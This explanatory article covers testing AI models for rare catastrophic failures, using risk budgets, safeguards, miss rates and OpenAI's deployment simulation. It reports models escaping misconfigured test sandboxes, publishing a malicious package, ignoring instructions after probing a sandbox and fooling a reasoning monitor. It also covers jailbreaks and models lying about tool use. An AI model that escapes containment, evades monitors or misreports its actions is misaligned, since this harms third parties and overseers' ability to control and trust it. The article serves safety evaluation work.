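# Testing AI Models for Rare, Severe Failures When Safeguards Are Meant to Catch Them

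## Why rare failures escape ordinary tests

Pre-deployment testing means running an AI model on a set of inputs before release and recording what it does, so that the developer can decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. It works well for frequent faults but badly for very rare, very harmful ones, because a popular model runs far more sessions (single conversations, or tasks from start to finish) in use than any developer can run in a test. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million sessions. In a test of 1 million sessions, the expected number of failures is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, so more than nine in ten such tests would find no such failure. If the public then starts 1 billion sessions a year, the expected number of failures is 100 a year.

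The running example will be that invented model, whose developer has set a limit of 0.01 catastrophic events a year, or one per century.

The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. With n sessions and a probability p of failure in each, the expected number is n × p, while the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−np). The two are nearly equal when np is small (at np = 0.1, the chance is about 0.095), but the gap widens as np grows. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, conclude that a model receiving 1 million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, would on average produce at least one such output daily. That average is correct, but their shorthand also equates it with the probability. At exactly one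 in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output on any given day is only about 63%.

In practice, the gap between test and use is at least as wide as in the example. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Even very large tests can miss rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed about 1.3 million real past conversations through unreleased models, across four releases. They warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a run of 1 million. The companion article, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the method's lower limit in those experiments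 at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

### The system under test

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get a different sampled answer each time, and a harmful answer with a probability of one in a thousand may never appear in a short trial. Testers can also have the software take the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy sampling, but this hides the variation entirely. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output runs commands, edits files or sends messages, sometimes over hundreds of steps. A grader is the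 person or program that labels what the model did. It is often another language model with written instructions. Williams and colleagues, for example, had one label the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because graders make mistakes, a measured failure rate is the rate at which the grader flags failures, which may differ from the rate at which the model fails.

A model's behaviour space consists of every situation it may meet and everything it may do in each one. For a coding agent, this includes a student asking for help with a loop, a bank engineer starting a database migration with the wrong credentials loaded, and every sequence of commands the agent might issue in either case. Typical cases, such as helping with the loop, fixing a bug or giving a wrong answer about a library function, make up nearly all real use and appear in an ordinary sample of it. The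 tail consists of behaviours too rare to appear reliably in such a sample. The tail behaviours that matter here are severe, such as deleting the bank's live records and their backups.

The failure rate is the probability that the model behaves in the specified harmful way in one session, before any safeguard acts. If the agent issues the deletion command in one session in 10 million, its failure rate is 10⁻⁷, whether or not the command takes effect. A downstream safeguard is anything outside the model that stops, limits or reveals a harmful action after the model has begun it. Examples are a filter that withholds an answer, a monitor that reads each command and can halt the session, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), a permission limit that makes backups read-only, and a person who must approve deletions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same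 arrangement, in which the model is one component of a larger system and external mechanisms monitor and constrain it.

A safeguard's miss rate is the probability that it fails to stop a harmful action that reaches it. A monitor that halts 99 deletion commands in 100 has a miss rate of 1%. Residual risk is the harm still expected after all safeguards have acted, and in the simplest case it is a product:

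residual risk = sessions × failure rate × miss rate

For the running example with that monitor, this gives 10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ × 0.01 = 1 catastrophe a year, which is a hundred times the developer's limit. To meet the limit, the developer would need a miss rate of one in 10,000, a failure rate a hundred times lower, or smaller reductions in both.

### Where the rarity comes from

A single failure rate can hide quite different facts about a model. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that this one fixed query produces the specified behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. The failure rate is the average of that quantity over everything users bring to the model:

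failure rate = Σ P(x) × p(x)

Here P(x) is the share of sessions in which situation x comes up, and p(x) is the elicitation probability in that situation. Suppose one situation arises in one session in 10 million and the model fails every time, while another arises in one session in 100 and the model fails once in 100,000 tries. Each contributes 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure rate, or 100 failures a year in the example, but a tester would have to search across many situations to find the first and sample many responses in the same situation to find the second. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) divides recent methods for estimating rare events in much the same way, into those for studying a distribution of inputs and those for studying the randomness of generation.

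**Rare situations.** An unusually well-documented case comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which in 2026 published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to attack a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, and a configuration error had left it open. In the worst incident Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python code, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic afterwards searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. (The search was a wide net and no random sample of use, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate.)

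When Anthropic rebuilt the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These figures are probably inflated because an automated auditor was trying to bring the behaviour out, and Anthropic does not know how often the necessary conditions arise in real use. Still, when a behaviour appears in most runs of the right scenario, it is rare mainly because the scenario is rare. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Someone has to think of such a situation, or find something close to it in usage records, and build it, because repeating familiar prompts would not have filled that gap.

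*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that forecasts of the worst failure tend to be too low when real use contains a rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set. In an experiment on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chat conversations, the forecast was lower than the highest score seen in deployment for all eleven models.

A model may also respond harmfully to a common situation only once in thousands of tries. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without wording designed to bypass the models' safety training. They first took one greedy answer per request, then 10,000 sampled answers per request, and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

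| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one try but are ten points apart after 10,000 tries. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found the same pattern. Many prompts produced no failures in up to three tries but failed intermittently when repeated more often, and the ranking of models changed as the number of tries rose. None of the five models in the table is near today's frontier, and the percentages count requests, not sessions, so they do not give a failure rate for anyone's product. They do show that a safe answer to a question is weak evidence about the next answer to it. The suitable test here is to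 sample the same situation many times, or to estimate the small probability with a method that needs less compute, rather than to invent new situations, which would add little.

Ordinary users may almost never type an input that causes severe harm, while attackers search for one on purpose. Such an input is called a jailbreak when it gets a model to do what its training should prevent. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, from Anthropic, describes a hypothetical technique that seems entirely ineffective after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after a million attempts in the world. How often such inputs appear depends on how many people are trying, how patient they are and what they have learned, so the frequency can change. Sessions are also no longer independent, because an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can reuse it and share it. The failure rate per session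 is therefore a poor measure of this risk. Testers instead estimate how much skill and effort a jailbreak requires by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model before others do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes progress in making models and their safeguards harder to bypass, but adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

The model itself may search for a weakness in its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained for very long tasks, that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results to a public code repository against its instructions. Earlier models had stopped when the sandbox blocked them. A ten-minute test of the newer model would have missed this failure.

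A tester needs more than one method when these causes combine, for example when a jailbreak succeeds on only one sampled answer in a thousand.

### Leaving the tail to the safeguards

Because ordinary tests cannot reach the rarest failures, a developer may decide to split the work between testing and safeguards. Testers carefully grade large samples of realistic, typical use until they know the common faults and their rates. Downstream safeguards then handle whatever the tests missed, including rare catastrophic actions.

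OpenAI comes close to this position after its experience with the long-running model. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must pair testing with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog likens such safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, and proposes many largely independent lines of defence. Using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that catastrophic risks demand a level of safety that no single technique is likely to reach. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers already work this way.

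The split above, however, goes further than OpenAI does. OpenAI recommends its replay method for common misbehaviour and purpose-built tests for rare, severe risks, and it says red-teaming and targeted analysis of rare cases are still necessary. It is unclear how much of that targeted work a developer could drop if the safeguards were good enough.

Safeguards are attractive partly because they can act on every session, including the 100 a year that matter, whereas testers can run only a finite number. With no safeguards, the developer in the example would need a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹. At that rate, a tester would have to run 100 billion sessions, equal to a century of use, to expect a single failure. A safeguard can also work without anyone knowing why the model went wrong. A sandbox with no route to the internet blocks an upload whether the model misread its situation, produced an unlucky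 sample or followed an attacker's instructions. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It later ran its cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking activity, on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that they would have stopped all three.

Those classifiers were off at the time, as is standard in cybersecurity evaluations, where they would flag nearly everything. So a safeguard covers every session only if it runs in every setting where the model acts.

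Safeguards have to work on catastrophic actions that nobody has yet seen. The developer in the example needs a miss rate of one in 10,000, but has no real catastrophic actions to measure it on before release and would collect only about 100 in the year after. Its evidence therefore has to come from substitutes such as known attacks and invented scenarios, and a safeguard may do well on those and badly on real cases. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It tested three guardrails that saw only the agent's proposed action. Of six plainly harmful actions, they caught six, three and six respectively, but none caught any of 24 hand-made scenarios where the danger lay in the surrounding circumstances, such as a robot arm swinging towards a worker. The set of scenarios is small, was designed to expose this weakness, and doesn't test sandboxes or human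 review, so the result is not an estimate of the miss rate in real use.

Anthropic tested its monitors on real transcripts, with mixed results. New monitors, built to detect and block sandbox escapes as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the four, because it treated as true the model's long argument that its surroundings were simulated.

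## Choosing which failures to test for and how rare each must be

A developer must define a failure before it can measure a failure rate or a miss rate. The definition has to be precise enough for a tester to stage the failure and a grader to recognise it, such as "the agent deletes a bank's live records and their backups" rather than "something catastrophic". The developer can then decide how often it could tolerate such an event.

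Nuclear engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what would have to go wrong next, and estimate the probability of each step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts the method to AI. A workbook guides the assessor through sampling the space of possible hazards, following causal chains forwards and backwards to connect each hazard with its harm, and documenting the reasoning behind the estimates and the uncertainty in them.

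### From a harm to a test

For a language model that runs behind safeguards, the procedure has six steps.

1. List the harmful outcomes. The entries should be losses in the world, such as a bank without its records, because several different behaviours can lead to the same loss.
2. Trace the steps from the model's behaviour to the harm. In the bank's case, an engineer loads the wrong credentials, and the agent takes the live database for a test copy, deletes it and then clears the backups. Working backwards from the loss turns up other routes. The agent might, for instance, write a faulty clean-up script that an employee runs a week later.
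3. Rate severity, reversibility and exposure. Severity is the size of the harm, reversibility is how far anyone can undo it, and exposure is the number of sessions a year in which the model is in a position to cause it. A bank can restore deleted records if a copy survives, but nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon once they have spread.
4. Note which safeguard stands on each path. A monitor that reads the agent's commands can halt the deletion. It is little use against the clean-up script, which does its damage after the session has ended, so that path depends on whoever reviews the script.
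5. Set a tolerable rate, in events a year.
6. Assign a test method. If the model may fail once in 10,000 sessions, testers can measure the rate by running ordinary sessions. If it may fail only once in a billion, they have to build the dangerous situation, search for it, or put more of their effort into testing the safeguards.

Developers already do parts of this. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), Google analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Anthropic follows a similar sequence for novel chemical and biological weapons in one of its periodic public Risk Reports, covering the threat, the models concerned, their current capabilities and behaviour, the mitigations, and the overall risk.

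The safeguards on a path can change as a model moves towards release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, use by employees and external release. During research, when OpenAI is less certain that a model will behave as intended, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. A sealed sandbox might therefore contain a deletion command during research, while only a monitor could catch it later, so the developer needs a separate entry for each stage.

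### The risk budget

To set a tolerable rate, the developer can extend the formula for residual risk by one factor:

expected events a year = sessions × failure rate × combined miss rate × probability that a missed action causes the harm

The combined miss rate is the probability that every safeguard on the path fails to stop the action. Multiplying the individual miss rates gives this figure only if the safeguards fail independently, and often they don't. The last factor covers what happens after the safeguards fail. For example, the agent may delete a database that the bank had backed up elsewhere the night before.

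The developer in the running example allows 0.01 catastrophic events a year in 1 billion sessions. It sets the last factor to 1, so that every missed action counts as a catastrophe:

10⁹ × failure rate × miss rate × 1 ≤ 0.01

failure rate × miss rate ≤ 10⁻¹¹

The model's failure rate per session multiplied by the safeguards' miss rate must be at most 1 in 100 billion. If the safeguards together miss one harmful action in 100, the model may fail at most once in a billion sessions. If they miss only one in a million, the model may fail once in 100,000 sessions. Both combinations meet the limit, but the evidence for them may differ a great deal. A developer that can demonstrate a miss rate of one in 100 but only hopes for one in a million should use one in 100 when calculating how often the model may fail.

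Setting the last factor to 1 is deliberately cautious. A developer that set it to 0.01 could accept a product of the other factors a hundred times higher, and would usually have little data to support that choice. Some harms justify a lower value because many things must still go right for the person causing them, but the developer should state that reason beside the number.

A failure rate also depends on which sessions are counted. Suppose that only 40 million of the billion sessions give the agent write access to a live system. A failure rate of 10⁻⁷ within those sessions means four failures a year, or a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ over all sessions. Both rates are correct, but multiplying the first by the full billion would give 100 failures a year, 25 times too many.

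The limit also has to cover all catastrophic failures together. If the developer lists 20 of them and divides the 0.01 equally, each may happen only 0.0005 times a year, and if all billion sessions are exposed, the allowed product for each falls to 5 × 10⁻¹³. Teams then have an incentive to leave hazards off the list, because a shorter list makes the remaining targets easier to meet. Reserving part of the 0.01 for unlisted failures reduces this incentive a little and acknowledges that the list may be incomplete.

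### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power, and thresholds in AI

Aviation regulators divide a budget in much this way. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart, a catastrophic failure condition in a large passenger aircraft should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and so arrived at one in a billion for each. They also require that no single failure, however improbable, cause a catastrophe.

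The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 reactor-years.

The invented developer's limit is moderately stricter than the aviation figure. If a session lasts ten minutes, a billion sessions take about 167 million hours. A single failure condition at the aviation limit would then cause about 0.17 catastrophes a year, 17 times what the developer allows for all its catastrophic failures combined.

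AI developers' thresholds are mostly set in words and based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical it requires the same during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, assesses the remaining risk and advises on deployment, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company placed its model Astra at Critical for cybersecurity because, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without someone directing it at every stage.

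Google's main thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, mark where a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" without mitigations. Version 3.1 added lower, tracked levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five critical and two tracked levels, and quotes definitions that depend on phrases such as "substantially accelerating" and "low to medium resourced actors". Google DeepMind (2025) says it explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable, but its thresholds include no annual rate.

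Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the new design as flexible and dependent on making a strong argument, with Risk Reports every three to six months. He considers it a plan of action and not a set of commitments. These three companies are typical in basing their policies on capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds among the common components, although several of the versions it covers are now out of date.

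There are good reasons to describe how rare a failure must be in words rather than as a probability. Aircraft engineers can run a part for thousands of hours and consult decades of accident records, whereas a new model has no record and its users keep finding new uses for it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats safety cases (written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) as a goal to work towards, and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each level of capability brings new complexity. A probability based on little data can also look more certain than it is.

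But verbal standards are open to interpretation, so two members of a safety group could agree that a risk is sufficiently minimised while their estimates of how often the harm will occur differ a thousandfold. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomes the new tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Even within a company, the meaning of "catastrophic" may vary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the EU AI Act in mind, notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's wording may change again, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

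A developer can use both kinds of threshold. Astra's rating establishes that the model could take part in a severe attack, which is reason enough to put such attacks on the hazard list. To decide how good the safeguards must be, the developer also needs a tolerable rate of attacks per year, even a rough one. Without it, nobody can tell whether a miss rate of one in 100 is adequate.

### Where to look in the behaviour space

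After choosing a hazard and a tolerable rate for it, testers still have to decide which situations to put the model in. Samples of real use work well for testing typical cases but are a poor source of rare ones.

OpenAI makes this division when it compares traditional evaluations with deployment simulation, its method of replaying past conversations. It uses "traditional evaluations" to mean sets of prompts that people have written, generated or picked from real traffic because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI rates these as better for rare but very harmful risks, because testers can target a behaviour that hardly ever occurs. It rates simulation as better for the range of problems likely to turn up in real traffic, because the sample does not depend on anyone's guess about what will go wrong.

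The two approaches also differ in realism and effort. Artificial prompts may make it obvious to a model that it is being tested, and this recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour. Replayed conversations seem to reduce the problem considerably. Traditional evaluations need new prompts, and often a new set-up, for each behaviour. Simulation takes a lot of initial work to build the infrastructure, but testers can then reuse the conversations and graders. A developer who wants to know how often its agent invents a library function should use simulation, but one worried about the deleted bank needs a purpose-built test.

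Prompts that caused past failures are easy to collect and useful for checking that a fix still works. They become weaker evidence over time because developers train against known faults, and the prompts themselves can end up in a model's training data. A good score may then show only that the model was trained on those prompts.

Experts can suggest situations that are missing from the developer's records. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked with police and policy experts on three fraud scenarios: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. The testers broke each request into a series of apparently harmless questions, as a real criminal might, and compared the help they received with what a web search would provide. The models gave minimal practical assistance with complex crime, but the broken-up requests drew more help than the institute's comparison.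 Openly available models retrained to remove their safety behaviour helped substantially more. The results therefore gave reason to test both broken-up requests and retrained models further. A web-search baseline also helps with the risk budget because it shows how much of the harm would have been possible without the model.

Developers should retest a model when they give it new tools or permissions, even if the model itself has not changed. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared multimodal models, which take images as well as text, with and without tools. The models refused harmful requests less often when they had tools, and this held when the researchers varied the length and format of the instructions. The two set-ups could not be identical, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. Even so, a refusal rate measured in plain chat may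 not hold when the model acts as an agent.

### Long conversations

On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published a paper on designing safety evaluations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its central warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". One of the paper's main subjects is the limits of single-prompt tests. People often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth.

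Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes an example from the paper in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers, so that the conversation can go differently on each run. The tested model fails the entire conversation if it responds inappropriately at any point.

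This rule suits a risk budget that measures risk per session. Suppose each reply has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. A test that grades single replies will find a failure rate of 0.1%, but a conversation of 50 replies has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Using the single-reply rate in the formula would understate the expected harm by a factor of almost 50.

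Real conversations are probably more complicated, because the chance of a bad reply can depend on what came before. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tracked the rate of safe responses turn by turn, continuing after a model's first unsafe response. Its results suggest that safety declined for reasons other than the prompts becoming more dangerous or more effective. If the length of a conversation itself weakens a model's refusals, a tester cannot reproduce the problem by copying the last message into a new conversation. The paper also notes that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models make evaluation part of assessing systemic risk but do not explicitly address the limits of single-turn tests.

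Simulated users may give up sooner than real people or escalate more predictably. In its criteria for evaluations of users' wellbeing, Anthropic asks researchers to state how simulated behaviour may differ from real behaviour and to check it against real usage where possible.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A test can cover the right situation but measure the wrong behaviour. Many safety tests record how often a model refuses, partly because refusals are easy to recognise. According to Ryan, Anthropic's November paper gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score well on such a test but fail to support a person in crisis or direct them to human help. The paper treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers intend. A flat refusal is rarely the best answer in biology or cybersecurity either,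 where a model should help with legitimate questions but withhold operational details that could enable harm.

Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how readily a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. It had already reported both measures in *Protecting well being of users*. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests that involved clear risk and refused 0.075% of benign ones. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.1, responded appropriately to 97.2% and refused no benign requests. Opus 4.5 improved on the risky requests, which matter most, and refused only slightly more benign ones. But it still responded inappropriately to 14 in every 1,000 risky requests, and the score doesn't measure how serious those failures were. A developer would need to separate slightly clumsy replies from dangerous ones before using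 that figure in the formula for a catastrophe.

The grader needs a definition that draws this distinction. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warns an AI grader may pass a response because it includes a caution, even though it also contains harmful information. Such graders may also score longer answers or models from their own developer higher. Anthropic recommends checking them against human experts and having specialists, such as biologists or psychologists, decide which responses are acceptable. Ryan notes that results can also change depending on whether a test is multiple-choice or open-ended and how its designers arrange the answers.

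### How the selection goes wrong

A list of past incidents is the easiest hazard list to write. OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of prompts for traditional evaluations is biased towards contexts where problems have already occurred. A developer who adds a test after each incident gets better at preventing repeats, but the next incident may arise under conditions that none of the tests include, as Anthropic's capture-the-flag incidents did. Working backwards from the loss helps because it can identify ways for the bank to lose its records that have never happened before.

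Some severe outcomes are nobody's responsibility. According to Rijo, Google's framework deliberately covers severe risks that stem from high-impact capabilities and leaves other risks to the company's general AI principles. A framework like this could miss the deletion of a bank's records, however damaging, because a model needs only permission and a mistake to delete them, not exceptional capability. Gaps can also occur inside a company if the security team handles break-ins, the policy team handles harmful answers, and each assumes the other handles accidents by coding agents. Every entry on the list should name a person who must supply its numbers and who can delay the release if they are missing.

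Other entries have an owner but no safeguard. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools. The unmonitored settings matter for the budget because the monitor's miss rate there is 1. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A test can also be a path to failure with no safeguard, as it was in Anthropic's incidents. Ryan reports that Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, and has added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need that access.

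Old records contain no examples of new abilities. A developer cannot learn from last spring's conversations how an agent will use a payments tool that arrives in autumn, and OpenAI warns that historical traffic may not match use after a new tool, a major product change or a jump in capability. Periodic reviews can lag as well. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered quite long at the present pace. Google tries to gain some warning by setting alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, to signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next scheduled assessment. A developer can also reopen the list whenever it adds a tool, widens a permission or changes the model.

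### Three entries from a hazard list

Suppose the developer in the running example allows a total of 0.01 catastrophes a year: 0.004 for the loss of a bank's records, 0.004 for help with a biological weapon, and 0.002 for catastrophes it has not listed. Payments to fraudsters are serious but limited in scale, so the developer sets a separate limit of 100 a year for them. All the figures are invented, and the failure rates apply only to exposed sessions.

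The weapon entry's permitted failure rate of one in 1,000 depends heavily on the last factor, which assumes that only one missed answer in 10,000 would lead to an attack. If every missed answer led to an attack, the permitted rate would drop to one in 10 million. The payments entry has no safeguard yet, but the developer could add a confirmation step. If that step missed one bad payment in ten, the model could fail ten times as often within the same limit.

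| | Bank's records lost | Help with a biological weapon | Payment to a fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | Agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, then clears the backups | User escalates over a long conversation and acts on the answer | Agent with a new payments tool accepts a forged invoice |
| Severity and reversibility | Catastrophic; permanent once the backups are gone | Catastrophic; permanent | Limited; the bank recovers most payments |
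| Exposed sessions a year | 40 million | 4 million | 10 million |
| Safeguards on the path | Command monitor and read-only backups | Output filter | None yet |
| Combined miss rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Chance that a missed action causes the harm | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Tolerable events a year | 0.004 | 0.004 | 100 |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
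| Owner | Head of coding products | Head of biosecurity | Head of payments |
| Test method | Rebuild the situation and run it repeatedly; test the monitor and backups separately | Red-teaming by biologists over long conversations; test the filter separately | Staged payments with forged invoices, then a small trial release |

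## Measuring how a model behaves in ordinary use

Once a developer has defined its failures and set its limits, it can measure the more common failures by giving the new model the kinds of requests that people already send. Deployment simulation does this by replaying conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the failure rates they forecast with those they later observed.

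### The five steps

1. Sample conversation openings. Testers pick user messages at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers the last message in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Audit for new failures. An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
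4. Estimate rates. Testers add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each one and count how often the grader flags it. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. Repeat the measurement after release. The same graders label real conversations with the new model, and testers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model for a recipe and then for the price of saffron. Testers keep both questions and the old model's recipe, then have the new model answer the question about saffron. If the new model claims to have looked up the price without running a search, the grader flags the reply.

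The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so testers never see how the user would have reacted to it. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but found that this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Their rates are therefore per reply, so a developer whose limit is per session has to convert them.

### What OpenAI measured

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 the team forecast 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to be working in the background.

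The team used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It left out business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, which other companies use to build on the models. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about how an agent that a bank runs through the API would behave.

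Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other used the old model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast for the new model. They expressed most errors as a ratio, dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 is wrong by 1.5× whether the true figure is 15 or 6.7.

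### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI reported a median error of 1.5×. Among the disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts.

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism. Every model scored 0% on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate rose or fell each time. Excluding those three cases shrinks simulation's advantage to nine out of ten, against seven out of ten for the prompts. The cases still matter, though, because a developer might be falsely reassured by a test that every model passes.

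The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied a good deal in quality, as these five categories show. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

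The team predicted that simulation would beat the assumption that nothing would change, but they found no support for this overall (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, then averaged the scores over all 20 categories. Simulation scored better in 11 categories and the old rates in nine, but simulation's poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its successes. This scoring gives most weight to common behaviours, so even a bad forecast for something as rare as extremism hardly affects the average.

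Simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This comparison slightly favours simulation, because choosing categories that changed guarantees that the old rate is wrong by at least 1.5×. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much. Still, the main reason to test a new model is to find out what has changed, and old rates can't show that.

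Calculator hacking is a form of dishonesty in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated audit would have found it before release, but they showed this only in hindsight, and for a fairly common behaviour. Their forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was much less successful, off by a factor of 21.

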